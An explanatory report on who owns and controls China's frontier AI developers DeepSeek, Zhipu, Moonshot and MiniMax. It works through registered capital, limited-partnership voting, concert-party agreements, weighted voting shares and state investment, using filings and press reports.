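# Who owns and controls China's frontier AI developers

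## What decides who controls a Chinese company?

DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax are four Chinese companies that develop large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Their models are among the most capable made in China, and investors put very large sums into all four during 2026. These investors included venture funds, the Chinese state, and internet companies such as Tencent and Alibaba. But how much of these companies an investor owns often differs greatly from how much control it has over them.

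DeepSeek's operating company is an unlisted limited liability company in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also set up the hedge fund High-Flyer Quant. Zhipu, whose legal name in English is Knowledge Atlas Technology, was China's largest language-model developer by 2025 revenue, Caixin Global (2026) reported. It has deep roots in Beijing's Tsinghua University, according to Conventus Law. Zhipu is a joint stock company, a mainland form whose capital is divided into shares. Since January 2026 it has had H shares, which are shares of a mainland company that trade in Hong Kong.

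Lawyers call a company onshore if it is incorporated in mainland China and offshore if it is incorporated anywhere else. Moonshot, the Beijing maker of the Kimi chatbot, turned its mainland company into a joint stock company on 29 July 2026, according to 钛媒体's *月之暗面完成工商变更登记，市场主体类型变更为股份有限公司*. The group also had a holding company in the Cayman Islands. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 13 November that Moonshot was deactivating the Cayman company and moving investors' stakes into the mainland one. MiniMax has its head office in Shanghai, but the company whose shares trade in Hong Kong is MiniMax Group Inc., a Cayman company formed in June 2021.

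### Where power over a company comes from

Someone who buys 30% of a small business usually gets 30% of the profits and 30% of the votes, and probably a seat or two on the board. Lawyers can separate these rights, which is useful to founders who need far more money than they have but don't want to give up control of the company to get it.

Shares alone give their holder an economic stake, a claim on part of the company's value and profits. Votes decide the outcome of the shareholders' meeting, which elects directors and approves changes to the company's charter. The board of directors appoints the managers and approves large contracts. A single board seat gives its holder information and a voice in decisions, but not much more. MiniMax's board, for instance, has nine members, one of whom runs strategic investment at Alibaba. MiniMax's *Proposed Revision of Existing Annual Caps for Continuing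 Connected Transactions* (2026), a circular to shareholders, records that this director abstained when the board voted on the company's dealings with Alibaba's cloud business.

Contracts can give someone power over a company without a transfer of shares. An investor may negotiate a veto over a sale of the company, or several shareholders may agree to vote together. An offshore group can even use a set of agreements to run a mainland company that it does not own. The mainland company is then called a variable interest entity (VIE).

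The state and the Communist Party also have authority over companies that does not depend on owning shares. Moonshot first asked for an exemption to keep its VIE structure, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi creator Moonshot revamps corporate structure to prepare for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). In May 2026 it told shareholders that it would dismantle its offshore structure to comply with tighter government requirements for overseas listings. Party organisations, the Communist Party's branches and committees inside companies, may be another channel for this authority.

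### Registered capital and the actual controller

Most ownership figures for mainland companies are based on registered capital, the total amount a company's owners have promised to pay in, or "subscribed". A public register records this amount. Each owner's share is that owner's subscription divided by the total.

Liu's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital* describes a simple case of this at DeepSeek in April 2026. Liang had subscribed 100,000 yuan of the company's 10 million yuan in registered capital, or 1%. He then subscribed another 5 million, which gave him 5.1 million out of 15 million, or 34%. The other shareholder, a partnership called Ningbo Cheng'en, sold nothing and still had its 9.9 million yuan, but its share fell from 99% to 66%.

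A company's registered capital has almost nothing to do with what it is worth. Moonshot's was about 2.24 million yuan (roughly US$330,000) in August 2026, according to 第一财经's *月之暗面增资至224万 增幅约47%* (2026), although investors had reportedly valued the company at $35 billion the month before. In September its registered capital rose to 11.58 million yuan, according to 财闻's *月之暗面增资 增幅达417.09%* (2026). An outsider can infer from this increase that the company issued new capital or reorganised what it had, but can learn very little about the price. Investors in a start-up normally pay far more than the registered capital they receive, and the company books the excess elsewhere in its accounts.

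Registered capital is a better, though imperfect, guide to votes. Under China's Company Law, shareholders of a limited liability company vote in proportion to their capital contributions unless the articles of association set a different rule. An ordinary resolution requires more than half of the votes, and changing the articles or the registered capital requires two-thirds.

Under Chinese law, a company's actual controller is whoever can in fact direct it, through shares, agreements or other arrangements. Liu's April report called Liang the actual controller and cited the data company Tianyancha for his "effective ownership" of 84.3%, against the 34% in his own name. A figure like 84.3% normally comes from multiplying stakes down each chain of companies and partnerships and adding up the results, so it estimates a person's economic stake. Someone can be the actual controller with a much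 smaller economic stake than that.

### How 1% of the money can carry all of the votes

The usual device is the limited partnership. Limited partners supply money and stay out of management. A general partner makes the decisions, including how to vote any shares the partnership owns.

Lantern AI, an invented company, has registered capital of 10 million yuan. Its founder directly holds 2 million (20%), a partnership holds 4 million (40%), and other shareholders hold the remaining 4 million (40%). The partnership raised 1 billion yuan to buy its stake. Outside investors put in 990 million as limited partners, and the founder's own small management company put in 10 million (1%) and serves as general partner.

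When Lantern's shareholders meet, the partnership counts as one shareholder with 40% of the votes. The general partner casts all of them, even though it owns only 1% of the partnership. The founder therefore controls 60% of the votes (20% directly and 40% through the partnership) with an economic stake of only 20.4% (the direct 20%, plus 1% of the partnership's 40%). The limited partners have 39.6% of the company's value but no vote in it.

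Outside investment dilutes a founder's control only if the investors get votes. Suppose Lantern needs more money and issues another 2.5 million yuan of registered capital to a second partnership, with the same general partner and the same 1% contribution. Of the new total of 12.5 million, the founder directly holds 16%, the old partnership 32%, and the new one 20%. The founder's economic stake has dropped to about 16.5%, but the founder's share of the votes has risen to 68%, enough to rewrite the articles alone.

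DeepSeek's investors in its second funding round of 2026 came in through a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan. When they joined, the share of the partnership's money that came from its managing partner, Hangzhou Chengce, fell from 83.33% to 0.0001%, according to 智东西's *千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (2026). Liang owns 99% of Hangzhou Chengce, which remained the managing partner. Two headlines of 20 November could therefore both be right. 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) reported that Liang's equity had shrunk, and IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) reported that he kept absolute control.

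The partnership agreement, however, may let the limited partners remove the general partner, or require their consent before certain votes. An outsider who hasn't read the agreement can tell who casts the partnership's votes, but not how much freedom the general partner has in casting them.

### Voting pacts and ten-vote shares

Zhipu's founders and managers rely on a concert party agreement, a contract in which shareholders agree to vote together. Knowledge Atlas' *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) lists five individuals and three partnerships as parties to the agreement, which dates from 5 April 2023. The parties promised to act in concert for as long as any of them holds shares. Together they held about 29.8% of the company before it sold new shares in July 2026 and about 28.6% afterwards.

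That is well short of half, but a block of this size can still win most votes if the other shareholders are scattered or don't vote. It can lose if they organise. The group also has some influence on the board, since three of the individuals in it, Liu Debing, Zhang Peng and Li Juanzi, were among the nine directors Knowledge Atlas (2026) listed in June. A pact like this also needs a rule for settling disagreements among its members, because whoever prevails within the group effectively votes the whole block.

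MiniMax uses weighted voting rights, with ten votes for each Class B share and one for each Class A share. On 21 August 2026 there were 268.1 million Class A shares and 81.1 million Class B shares, which together carried about 1,079 million votes. The founder, Yan Junjie, controlled 5 million Class A and 74.1 million Class B shares through several companies, giving him 22.7% of the shares and 69% of the votes.

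The Hong Kong exchange attaches conditions to this. Under the terms in MiniMax's *Share Capital*, a chapter of its draft listing document, every share has just one vote on five kinds of decision:

- amending the company's constitution
- varying the rights of a class of shares
- appointing or removing an independent director
- appointing or removing the auditors
- winding the company up voluntarily

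On those matters, Yan's share of the vote falls back to 22.7%. The extra votes are also personal to the founder and cannot be sold. They lapse if the founder dies, leaves the board or, outside a few permitted arrangements, transfers the shares. A general partner in a private company faces no such limits unless its investors negotiated them.

### What the register, a prospectus and the press can show

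The official register is the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System. Qichacha and Tianyancha are commercial services that collect and link its entries and sell the result. These records are very good evidence for names, dates and proportions. DeepSeek had not disclosed the details of its second funding round when Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) appeared, but the investors' names were public because the partnership had to register them.

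刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, pointed out that the registration change did not give the size of the round, and that the reported 105.5 billion yuan came from the press. The register does allow a rough check. Tencent supplied 9.5653% of the partnership's money, and 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*, relays a report that Tencent paid 10 billion yuan. If everyone paid the same price, the partnership took in about 104.5 billion. A state fund bought a small stake in DeepSeek directly at the same time, and adding that stake at the same price gives 105.5 billion. The valuation fits a little less well. The new capital was 17.4% of the company, which implies a total value of about 605 billion yuan, compared with 615.5 billion in the press. The leaked numbers are probably close, but the register cannot confirm them.

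Qichacha and Tianyancha cannot sell information that nobody had to file. A company registers its shareholders and their subscriptions, but not their side agreements. The register therefore does not show vetoes, promises to buy shares back, lock-ups (periods when an investor may not sell), voting pacts, or private arrangements in which one person holds shares for another. Both services use the filed shares to identify a company's actual controller and calculate effective stakes, so their results can be wrong if a contract assigns control or ownership differently. They also cannot trace ownership abroad this way, because China's register does not list the shareholders of a Cayman company.

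A Hong Kong prospectus fills many of these gaps. Directors are legally liable for false statements in it, and it must trace control back to people. In its draft listing document, MiniMax traced Yan's holding through several offshore companies and a family-style trust, run by a professional trustee, that he had set up for his own benefit. Later filings keep this information fairly current. As in the Lantern example, the August circular attributes about 6% of MiniMax's Class A shares to Colm O'Connell because he owns the general partners of the funds behind them, regardless of who put up the money.

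Companies publish a prospectus only when they are going public. DeepSeek has not published one. The Information reports that Moonshot has applied confidentially to list in Hong Kong (*Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*). Press reports are the main source on both companies' private terms. Fortune (2026), citing The Information, reported that the commercial investors in DeepSeek's first round accepted a five-year lock-up and no voting rights, while a state fund invested directly, with voting rights and no lock-up.

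Reports like this rely mostly on anonymous sources, and outlets copy one another, so five articles may all trace back to one source. They can also include information that no filing would. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), published in the STAR Market Daily, reports that one state-owned investor stayed out of DeepSeek's second round because its own requirements ruled out investing through the holding structure. The register supports part of Fortune's account, since it shows the state fund as a direct shareholder of DeepSeek and the second-round commercial investors inside a partnership that Liang's company manages. The only evidence for the lock-up is the reporting.

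## Who controls DeepSeek?

Liang Wenfeng controls DeepSeek. He directs about 99.6% of the votes in its operating company, through shares in his own name and three partnerships, and owns roughly two-thirds of its value. Outside investors reportedly put in more than 136 billion yuan during 2026, but together they have less than half a percent of the votes, and one state fund holds all of those. The least certain part of this calculation is who manages Ningbo Cheng'en, the partnership that holds almost half of the company, because the best evidence on that dates from January 2025.

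### High-Flyer's role

Press reports often treat DeepSeek as a subsidiary of High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund. In April 2026, for example, Liu wrote that DeepSeek had relied for years on its parent company's profits. High-Flyer certainly started the project. 于 (2023), in *The Madness of High-Flyer*, reported that in May 2023 it gave the name DeepSeek to a new, independent organisation for building large models. According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*, all of DeepSeek's funding came from High-Flyer's balance sheet until 2026. 投中网 (2026) reported in *梁文锋攒了一个老乡局* that Liang had approached outside investors early on but dropped the idea because he wanted to do frontier research and they wanted profits.

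Exovera, a data company that works for governments and businesses, compiled DeepSeek's registration details in a profile dated 31 January 2025. DeepSeek then had two shareholders, Ningbo Cheng'en with 99% and Liang with 1%. Cheng'en was a partnership between Liang (50.1%), another partnership called Ningbo Chengxin Rouzhao (49.8%) and a small company called Ningbo Chengpu (0.1%). Liang also had a share of Chengxin, alongside Zheng Dawei (a managing director of High-Flyer), Chen Zhe (High-Flyer's chief strategy officer), Li Huan and others. So people who ran the hedge fund owned DeepSeek personally, and the hedge fund itself was not among the named owners.

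One table in the Exovera profile can give the opposite impression, because it lists the High-Flyer group's affiliates with a percentage beside each, including 84.29% for DeepSeek. It also gives 85% for High-Flyer's own main company and 84.15% for a subsidiary in which that company holds 99%. Since 99% of 85% is 84.15%, the percentages must be the stakes of someone who owns 85% of High-Flyer. That person is almost certainly Liang, whom Exovera names as High-Flyer's controlling shareholder. DeepSeek and High-Flyer were therefore sister companies, with one man owning about 85% of each.

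DeepSeek's Hangzhou company dates from 17 July 2023, but Cheng'en did not exist until 31 July and became a shareholder only in August, so someone else must have held the shares until then. The Beijing subsidiary is older still (16 May 2023), so it must also have had an earlier owner. High-Flyer is the obvious candidate in both cases. Exovera relays a report that one of the hedge fund's companies, Ningbo High-Flyer Investment Management, established DeepSeek in 2023, but Exovera's profile does not list the shareholders before August of that year.

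In January 2025, DeepSeek had only 10 million yuan in registered capital. It estimated that training a single model, V3, cost about $5.6 million, roughly four times as much, so most of High-Flyer's money must have reached it by another route. High-Flyer could have lent the money, paid DeepSeek for services, or let it use High-Flyer's computers, none of which would carry voting rights. A loan would make High-Flyer a creditor, and DeepSeek would have to disclose it in a prospectus if it were still outstanding.

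### Liang's purchase in April 2026

Liang subscribed 5 million yuan in April, raising his direct holding in DeepSeek from 1% to 34%. His economic stake rose much less, from 84.3% to about 89.5%, because he already owned about 84.14% of Cheng'en, counting his direct 50.1% and his indirect holding through 68.21% shares of both Chengxin and Chengpu. Liu gave Liang's stake after the purchase as 84.3%, which matches his stake before it.

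The votes in Liang's own name rose far more, to 34%. A shareholder with over a third of the votes can block any resolution that needs two-thirds, including a change to the articles of association, so Liang could now do this without Cheng'en or anyone in it. The timing was probably deliberate. Eleven days before the news of his purchase, The Information had reported that DeepSeek was looking for outside investors.

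### The first round

In April DeepSeek reportedly wanted to raise at least $300 million. By mid-June it had raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.5 billion). 金融界's *消息称DeepSeek拟登陆科创板，聘请中信证券筹备IPO* (2026) lists the investors' approximate contributions. Liang put in 20 billion yuan, Tencent 10 billion, and the battery maker CATL and an affiliated fund 5 billion between them. NetEase, JD.com, Monolith and IDG Capital put in 3 billion each. Two smaller investment firms, Loyal Valley and Shixiang, put in 1.5 billion each, and the state's national AI fund put in 980 million.

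The state played a smaller part in the funding round than many people had expected. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) mentions earlier speculation that the Big Fund, the state's main semiconductor investment fund, would lead the round.

The new shareholders appeared on the register in July. 敖 (2026) reported in *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* that Hangzhou Chengli, a partnership formed in mid-May, held about 8.52% of DeepSeek and the national AI fund about 0.28%. Chengli's partners were the investors in the press list, and their stakes in the partnership were nearly proportional to their reported payments. Tencent reportedly supplied a third of the outside commercial money and held just over 33% of the partnership. CATL and its affiliate held about 16.7%, and NetEase, JD.com and IDG held about 10% each. The press amounts and the registered shares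 come from different kinds of source, so this match is good evidence that the leaked amounts are right.

Outside investors paid about 31 billion yuan for 8.8% of the company, which values the whole at about 352 billion. Press estimates ranged from around 330 billion (刘) to 400 billion (Jiang). *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO* (智通财经, 2026) put the value at more than 350 billion, which best fits the calculation from the stake.

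Liang's company Hangzhou Chengce manages Chengli and votes its shares. According to 郑, the investors in the partnership have no votes in DeepSeek. The five-year lock-up that Fortune reported would also prevent them from selling until about mid-2031. Only the national AI fund, as a direct shareholder, is reportedly exempt from both restrictions.

The investors knew DeepSeek's priorities when they invested. According to a source who spoke to Jiang, Liang said at an online meeting in May that DeepSeek wanted to work only on what made its models more intelligent. The investors have no votes, so any who come to dislike this plan can rely only on whatever their contracts say and on Liang's legal duties to them.

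### The second round

DeepSeek began raising money again in mid-July, about a month after it closed the first round. The target started at 50 billion yuan, and DeepSeek raised it twice before settling on about 105.5 billion, 刘 reported. 智东西, citing The Information, attributed the increase to higher AI chip prices and to DeepSeek wanting to build up a reserve of computing power.

This time the money went into Hangzhou Chengyan, a partnership formed in August, which Chengce also manages. 东方财富网's *超30家公司入股梁文锋旗下企业，中信证券、兆易创新在列，小红书、Vivo等间接入股* (2026) dates the change of partners to 17 November. Chengyan received 3,438,974 yuan of new registered capital, or 17.265% of DeepSeek.

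Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for 9.5653% of Chengyan, or about 30,400 yuan for each yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital. The STAR Market Daily separately reported that a Monolith fund invested 7.5 billion yuan, which gives the same price. At that price, DeepSeek's registered capital before the round was worth 500 billion yuan, the valuation that 智通财经 had reported in September. The new money brings the total to only about 605 billion, so the 615.5 billion reported in the press is probably a mistake, unless it includes something that is not in the register.

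Chengyan took all but 32,237 yuan of the new capital. An existing shareholder must have taken the rest, since Chengyan was the only new name on the register. At 30,400 yuan per yuan of capital, that remainder cost 980 million yuan, exactly what the national AI fund reportedly paid in the first round. The fund almost certainly invested the same sum again, as Tencent did.

The next table converts these payments into shares of DeepSeek. Where the press gave no second-round amount for an investor, the table applies the same price to that investor's registered share of Chengyan.

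| Investor | First round (billion yuan) | Second round (billion yuan) | Indirect share of DeepSeek, November 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tencent | 10 | 10 | 4.0% |
| CATL and affiliated funds | 5 | 10 | 2.8% |
| Monolith | 3 | 7.5 | 1.9% |
| China Mobile | – | 8 | 1.3% |
| CITIC Securities | – | 8 | 1.3% |
| IDG Capital | 3 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| NetEase | 3 | 2.5 | 1.1% |
| Fund linked to China Life | – | 5 | 0.8% |
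| JD.com | 3 | – | 0.7% |
| China Telecom | – | 3 | 0.5% |

Some of these investors have outside investors of their own. Monolith's fund had 13 listed companies among its investors, including the video site Bilibili and the drinks chain Mixue, according to the STAR Market Daily. Chengyan's other partners include the delivery company Meituan, the social network Xiaohongshu, the phone maker vivo, the carmaker Geely and the chip designer GigaDevice. Alibaba reportedly discussed an investment in April, but it is not a named partner in Chengli or Chengyan.

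### How much of the second round was state money?

The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reported that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions had joined the round. State capital made up 27% of it, according to press reports that 刘 relays. He gives no breakdown, but adding up individual investors' shares reproduces the figure. China Mobile, China Telecom, CITIC Securities, the fund linked to China Life and two vehicles of the investment bank CICC supplied about 24.6% of the money. A fund linked to the chipmaker SMIC adds 1.6%, and the national AI fund's second payment adds 0.9%, for a total of 27.1%. Whether the SMIC-linked fund counts as state money is debatable, and without it the total is 25.6%.

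On the wider count, these state-linked investors own about 5% of DeepSeek and cast about 0.4% of the votes.

Some state money also arrives through privately managed funds, so this kind of count misses it. 投中网 traced about 3.55 billion yuan in the two rounds to investors from Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province. These investors included local state funds and private businesses, and the outlet warned that its total combined money committed to funds with money allocated to DeepSeek itself. 智通财经 named state capital from the city of Hefei among the new investors, but no Hefei body is among Chengyan's 31 new partners. If Hefei did invest, it probably went through one of the funds.

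DeepSeek could be selective about its investors. A source told the STAR Market Daily that some investors asked for better terms through their fund managers, and that most heard the terms were not negotiable. DeepSeek also vetted the people behind the funds and turned down one investor that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. Some industrial companies could take part only as limited partners in a fund that was itself a limited partner in Chengyan, which put two managers between them and DeepSeek's shares. Investors received little information about the company. Some who mainly wanted a financial return decided to wait after considering the price, taxes and other costs.

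In the second round, DeepSeek made no exception for the state-owned investor whose rules prohibited such a structure, and raised the money without it. State ownership alone was not enough to secure a direct stake. The national AI fund may have had more leverage because of its standing, or because it invested earlier, before DeepSeek had taken any outside money.

### Counting the votes

DeepSeek's registered capital after the November change was 19,918,707 yuan. DoNews' *梁文锋任职16家企业* (2026) still gave that figure, rounded, on 4 December. If DeepSeek's articles follow the default rule that votes are proportional to capital, the votes divide as follows.

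| Shareholder | Registered capital (yuan) | Votes | Who casts them | Liang's economic stake |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Liang Wenfeng | 5,100,000 | 25.60% | Liang | 25.60% |
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 9,900,000 | 49.70% | Chengpu, on 2025 records | 41.82% |
| Hangzhou Chengyan | 3,438,974 | 17.27% | Chengce | close to 0 |
| Hangzhou Chengli | about 1,401,000 | 7.04% | Chengce | close to 0 |
| National AI fund | about 78,000 | 0.39% | the fund | 0 |
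| **Total** | **19,918,707** | **100%** | **Liang directs about 99.6%** | **67.42%** |

The entries for Chengli and the national AI fund are estimates based on the rounded percentages in the July reports and the assumption that the fund bought the 32,237 yuan of capital that Chengyan did not take.

Chengce needed almost no money to get its votes. When Liang and Chengce were Chengyan's only partners, contributions to the partnership totaled 6,000 yuan, of which Chengce's share was 5,000, or 83.33%. Chengce apparently still has 5,000 yuan there, but its share fell to 0.0001% because the new partners' registered contributions totaled about 3.44 billion yuan. With that stake and its position as managing partner, Chengce votes shares that cost outside investors about 104.5 billion yuan.

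The figure of 3.44 billion is only about a thirtieth of what the investors reportedly paid, and almost exactly 1,000 times Chengyan's registered capital in DeepSeek. The partners seem to have chosen it because it made the partnership easy to divide, and to have booked the rest of the money elsewhere. The figure is therefore not evidence for or against the reported size of the round.

China's Partnership Enterprise Law requires a limited partnership's agreement to state when and how the partners can remove the managing partner, but outsiders don't know Chengyan's terms. Liang would be secure if removal requires proof of serious misconduct. His hold on those votes would be much weaker if a majority of the investors can replace Chengce at will, though investors with so little bargaining power are unlikely to have won such a clause.

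Cheng'en matters more than the two new partnerships combined. Without its 49.70%, Liang would direct 49.90% of the votes, just short of a majority. Exovera recorded Chengpu as Cheng'en's representative in January 2025, which is the managing partner's role in a Chinese limited partnership. Liang then held 68.21% of Chengpu, if the column in Exovera's table tracks his stake. A stake above two-thirds would let him change both Chengpu's management and its articles. A different man, Liang Jian, was Chengpu's legal representative, the person who signs for a company. The post lets him act for Chengpu from day to day, but the shareholders can replace him by changing the management.

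Cheng'en is unlikely to have changed managers. The November coverage of DeepSeek does not mention a new one, and the economic stake that IT之家 reported for Liang fits Cheng'en's ownership in January 2025. If someone else had taken over as manager, Liang would still hold most of the economic interest in DeepSeek, but he would need another shareholder's support to pass an ordinary resolution.

### What can the national AI fund do with 0.39%?

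The only shareholder outside Liang's group is the national AI fund, a limited partnership. When the fund started in January 2025, its main backer was the Big Fund's third phase, whose largest shareholder is the Ministry of Finance. The Big Fund has therefore invested in DeepSeek indirectly, with far less money than early speculation suggested.

The fund cannot block anything that Liang supports, and it has far less than the 10% of votes a shareholder needs to demand an extra shareholders' meeting. Its votes would matter only if Liang and Cheng'en were on opposite sides, which will not happen as long as Liang controls Chengpu. In that case, Cheng'en would have 49.70% of the votes and Liang's other holdings 49.90%, so the fund could decide every ordinary resolution.

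Being a shareholder matters more to the fund than the votes its shares carry. Under the Company Law, any shareholder in a limited liability company can ask to inspect its accounting books and, in some circumstances, sue its directors on the company's behalf. Tencent has about ten times the fund's economic stake but lacks these rights against DeepSeek because the partnerships hold the shares. The fund may have negotiated further rights by contract.

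A mainland listing would weaken the fund's legal position. DeepSeek would first have to become a joint stock company, as Moonshot did in July. Under the Company Law, only shareholders with at least 3% of such a company can normally inspect its accounting books, and only those with at least 1% can normally sue on its behalf. The fund would need other shareholders' support or a contract to keep its current rights.

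### Liang's economic stake and his 20 billion yuan

IT之家 put Liang's combined direct and indirect stake at about 67.42% after the November round. That matches his 25.60% direct stake plus 41.82% through Cheng'en, his 84.14% share of its 49.70% holding. The total includes practically nothing from Chengli or Chengyan, whose value belongs to their investors. The other people in Cheng'en, including his High-Flyer colleagues, hold about 7.9% of DeepSeek through it.

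Liang's stake is worth about 408 billion yuan at the price of the second round. In December, DoNews mentioned a rumour that his fortune was nearly 1.1 trillion yuan. For that to be true, DeepSeek would have to be worth about 1.6 trillion yuan, unless most of his wealth is in other assets.

Liang's reported investment of 20 billion yuan in the first round is much harder to trace. DeepSeek's registered capital rose by about 1.447 million yuan in July, and Chengli and the national AI fund took all of the increase. At the price they paid, 20 billion yuan would have bought about another 930,000 yuan of registered capital, more than 5% of the company, but Liang's registered holding did not change. He cannot have invested much through Chengli either, because the outside investors' shares of that partnership add up to nearly 100%.

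Liang may have paid the 20 billion yuan for the 5 million yuan of capital he subscribed in April. He would then have paid 4,000 yuan for each yuan of capital, which would value the whole company at 60 billion yuan, or about $8.8 billion. The Information reported in mid-April that DeepSeek was seeking investors at a valuation of over $10 billion, so the price is at least plausible for that month. It would be less than a fifth of the price Tencent paid in June.

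Liang could also have added the money to DeepSeek's reserves without taking new capital, lent it to the company, or promised it and not yet paid. Only DeepSeek's accounts or the contracts for the round could show which of these happened. The answer matters most to Liang's colleagues in Cheng'en. A cheap purchase in April would have reduced their share of the company, whereas a payment into the reserves would have made their shares more valuable at his expense.

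Liang's 20 billion matters much less for control. The Next Web credited it with keeping him in charge, and one of Jiang's sources took much the same view, but outsiders would have held only about 14% of DeepSeek even if they had supplied all 51 billion at the same price and kept their votes. If Liang did pay the 20 billion, it let the company raise 51 billion while selling just 8.8% of itself to other people.

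### A listing in Shanghai

Liu recalled that Liang used to say he was in no hurry to list DeepSeek and that listing was not the goal. According to a transcript of a four-hour meeting with investors, in a document on Gelonghui's website, Liang said the founders never set out to take the company public. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek has confirmed that the transcript is genuine.

Reuters reported on 9 September that DeepSeek had hired CITIC Securities to prepare a share offering on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies (summarised in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO*, 2026). A source later confirmed the appointment to another Chinese newspaper, 郑 reported. In late September, Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture firm Hillhouse, became DeepSeek's first chief financial officer.

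CITIC Securities is now both an adviser on DeepSeek's listing and an indirect investor in the company. Through a subsidiary, it supplied 7.65% of Chengyan's money, which gives it about 1.3% of DeepSeek's value. It would therefore profit from a high share price while helping to prepare the documents that other investors will rely on.

DeepSeek plans to file a prospectus at the end of 2026 and list in 2027, according to 刘, which is a tight schedule. 金融界's *DeepSeek据报筹备科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026) added that when Reuters reported on the listing in September, CITIC was examining DeepSeek's business and finances but had not signed a formal guidance agreement with the company. Under such an agreement, a securities firm trains a company's managers and main shareholders in the rules for listed companies, and mainland regulators normally expect this to take at least three months. On 4 December, DoNews still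 used a limited liability company's name for DeepSeek, so it apparently had not yet converted to a joint-stock company.

A prospectus would have to identify DeepSeek's actual controller and explain how he controls it, which should establish who manages Cheng'en. The listing would reduce Liang's control only slightly. If DeepSeek sold new shares equal to 10% of its capital after the sale, he would still direct about 90% of the votes. Investors in Chengli and Chengyan would gain votes only if the partnerships transferred the shares to them. For those who invested in the first round, the reported lock-up would last about four years after a 2027 listing.

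## Who controls Zhipu, and what has state money bought?

Zhipu's founders have more votes than anyone else in the company, but far fewer than Liang has at DeepSeek. They and their partnerships have promised to vote together, and together they had about 28.6% of the votes after the July 2026 share sale. Liu Debing, Zhipu's chairman, casts roughly three-quarters of those himself. State-linked investors own about 17% of Zhipu, more than three times their share of DeepSeek, and their shares carry full voting rights. They supplied half of the money Zhipu raised before it went public, but the special rights they got in return ended when it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026.

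### From a university laboratory to the stock exchange

Zhipu grew out of the Knowledge Engineering Group in Tsinghua University's computer science department. Li Juanzi leads the group, which worked with Tang Jie to develop the GLM framework behind Zhipu's models. On 11 June 2019, Li, Tang, Liu Debing, Xu Bin and Zhang Peng set up the company with two outside investors, a venture fund and a technology-transfer company. Beijing Lianpai, a limited partnership with Liu as its general partner, held nearly half of the 10 million yuan in registered capital, and Tang held 22%. The founders and Lianpai together held 77%.

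Zhipu is still close to Tsinghua. It works with the university's Knowledge Engineering Group on research, and Li sits on Zhipu's board. But Tsinghua was not among the shareholders Zhipu named when it listed. The relationship connects Zhipu to the state, because Tsinghua is a public university, but it doesn't give the university any shareholder votes.

Zhipu raised 8.36 billion yuan in eight rounds before listing, and the new shares steadily diluted the founders.

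| Date | Event | Founders' group |
|---|---|---:|
| June 2019 | Founding | 77.4% |
| March 2025 | Conversion to a joint stock company | 37.0% |
| December 2025 | Eve of the listing | 33.0% |
| 8 January 2026 | Hong Kong listing | 30.2% |
| 4 February 2026 | Extra shares sold under the listing's over-allotment option | 29.8% |
| July 2026 | Sale of new H shares to institutions | 28.6% |

The founders would have lost much more without the staff share plan. In August 2021 Lianpai transferred 12% of the company to two employee partnerships, Huihui and Zhideng. The partnerships later received another 5.5 million yuan of registered capital, and they held 16.6% of Zhipu just before the listing. Liu is the sole general partner of both and casts all their votes. Without the extra capital, the group would have held less than a quarter of the company at that point.

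### How much of the group is Liu?

Liu is also the general partner of Lianpai. Through the three partnerships and a few shares in his own name, he casts 21.8% of Zhipu's votes. Tang has 5.8%, and Li, Xu and Zhang Peng have about 1% between them. Liu's economic stake is only about 12%, assuming he still owns the 92.7% of Lianpai he had at the founding. Huihui alone has 426 limited partners, all current or former employees. Zhipu has disclosed that no limited partner in either staff partnership has any right that could affect Liu's control of it. Outsiders have no such assurance about DeepSeek's partnerships.

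The group's voting agreement may matter less than it seems. If its members settle disagreements by counting shares, Liu decides how the whole group votes. If they have to be unanimous, Tang can hold up a decision despite having only about a quarter as many votes as Liu. Without the agreement, Liu would still have nearly four times as many votes as the largest outside shareholder, the venture firm Legend Capital, whose funds hold 5.8%.

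Earlier mainland filings could name Liu and Tang together as Zhipu's actual controllers because mainland company law sets no minimum stake for an actual controller. *Zhipu AI becomes first of China's 'AI Six' to pursue IPO* (Chang and Li, 2025) reports that Zhipu signed an agreement on 31 March 2025 to prepare for a mainland listing and filed its first documents in April. At the time, Tang held 7.4% of the company and Liu only 0.3% in his own name. Counting Liu's partnerships, the two men cast nearly 36% of the votes, and the agreement with the other founders brought this to 37%. Hong Kong's rules do set a threshold, and they count the votes of everyone in the group.

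### Below 30%

Under Hong Kong's Listing Rules, a shareholder or group is a controlling shareholder if it has at least 30% of the votes or can decide who fills most of the board's seats. Zhipu's founders only just qualified when the company listed. Four weeks later, the over-allotment option added about 5.6 million shares, which took the founders' group below 30% even though none of its members had sold shares and their agreement hadn't changed. By July, the company was calling them the "Single Largest Group of Shareholders".

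The founders also lost some freedom to increase their stake, which was more useful than the title. Under Hong Kong's Takeovers Code, anyone who crosses 30%, alone or with others, must normally offer to buy all the remaining shares. While the group was above 30%, it could have bought up to 2% more of the company each year without making an offer. Now it can't buy its way back above 30% without bidding for all the shares outside the group, which were worth about HK$528 billion at the price of the July sale.

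Liu and his colleagues can pass an ordinary resolution alone if turnout at a shareholders' meeting is below about 57%, and they can block a change to the articles of association if turnout is below about 86%. This gives them something close to a veto on major changes, but they need other shareholders' support to pass anything when turnout is high.

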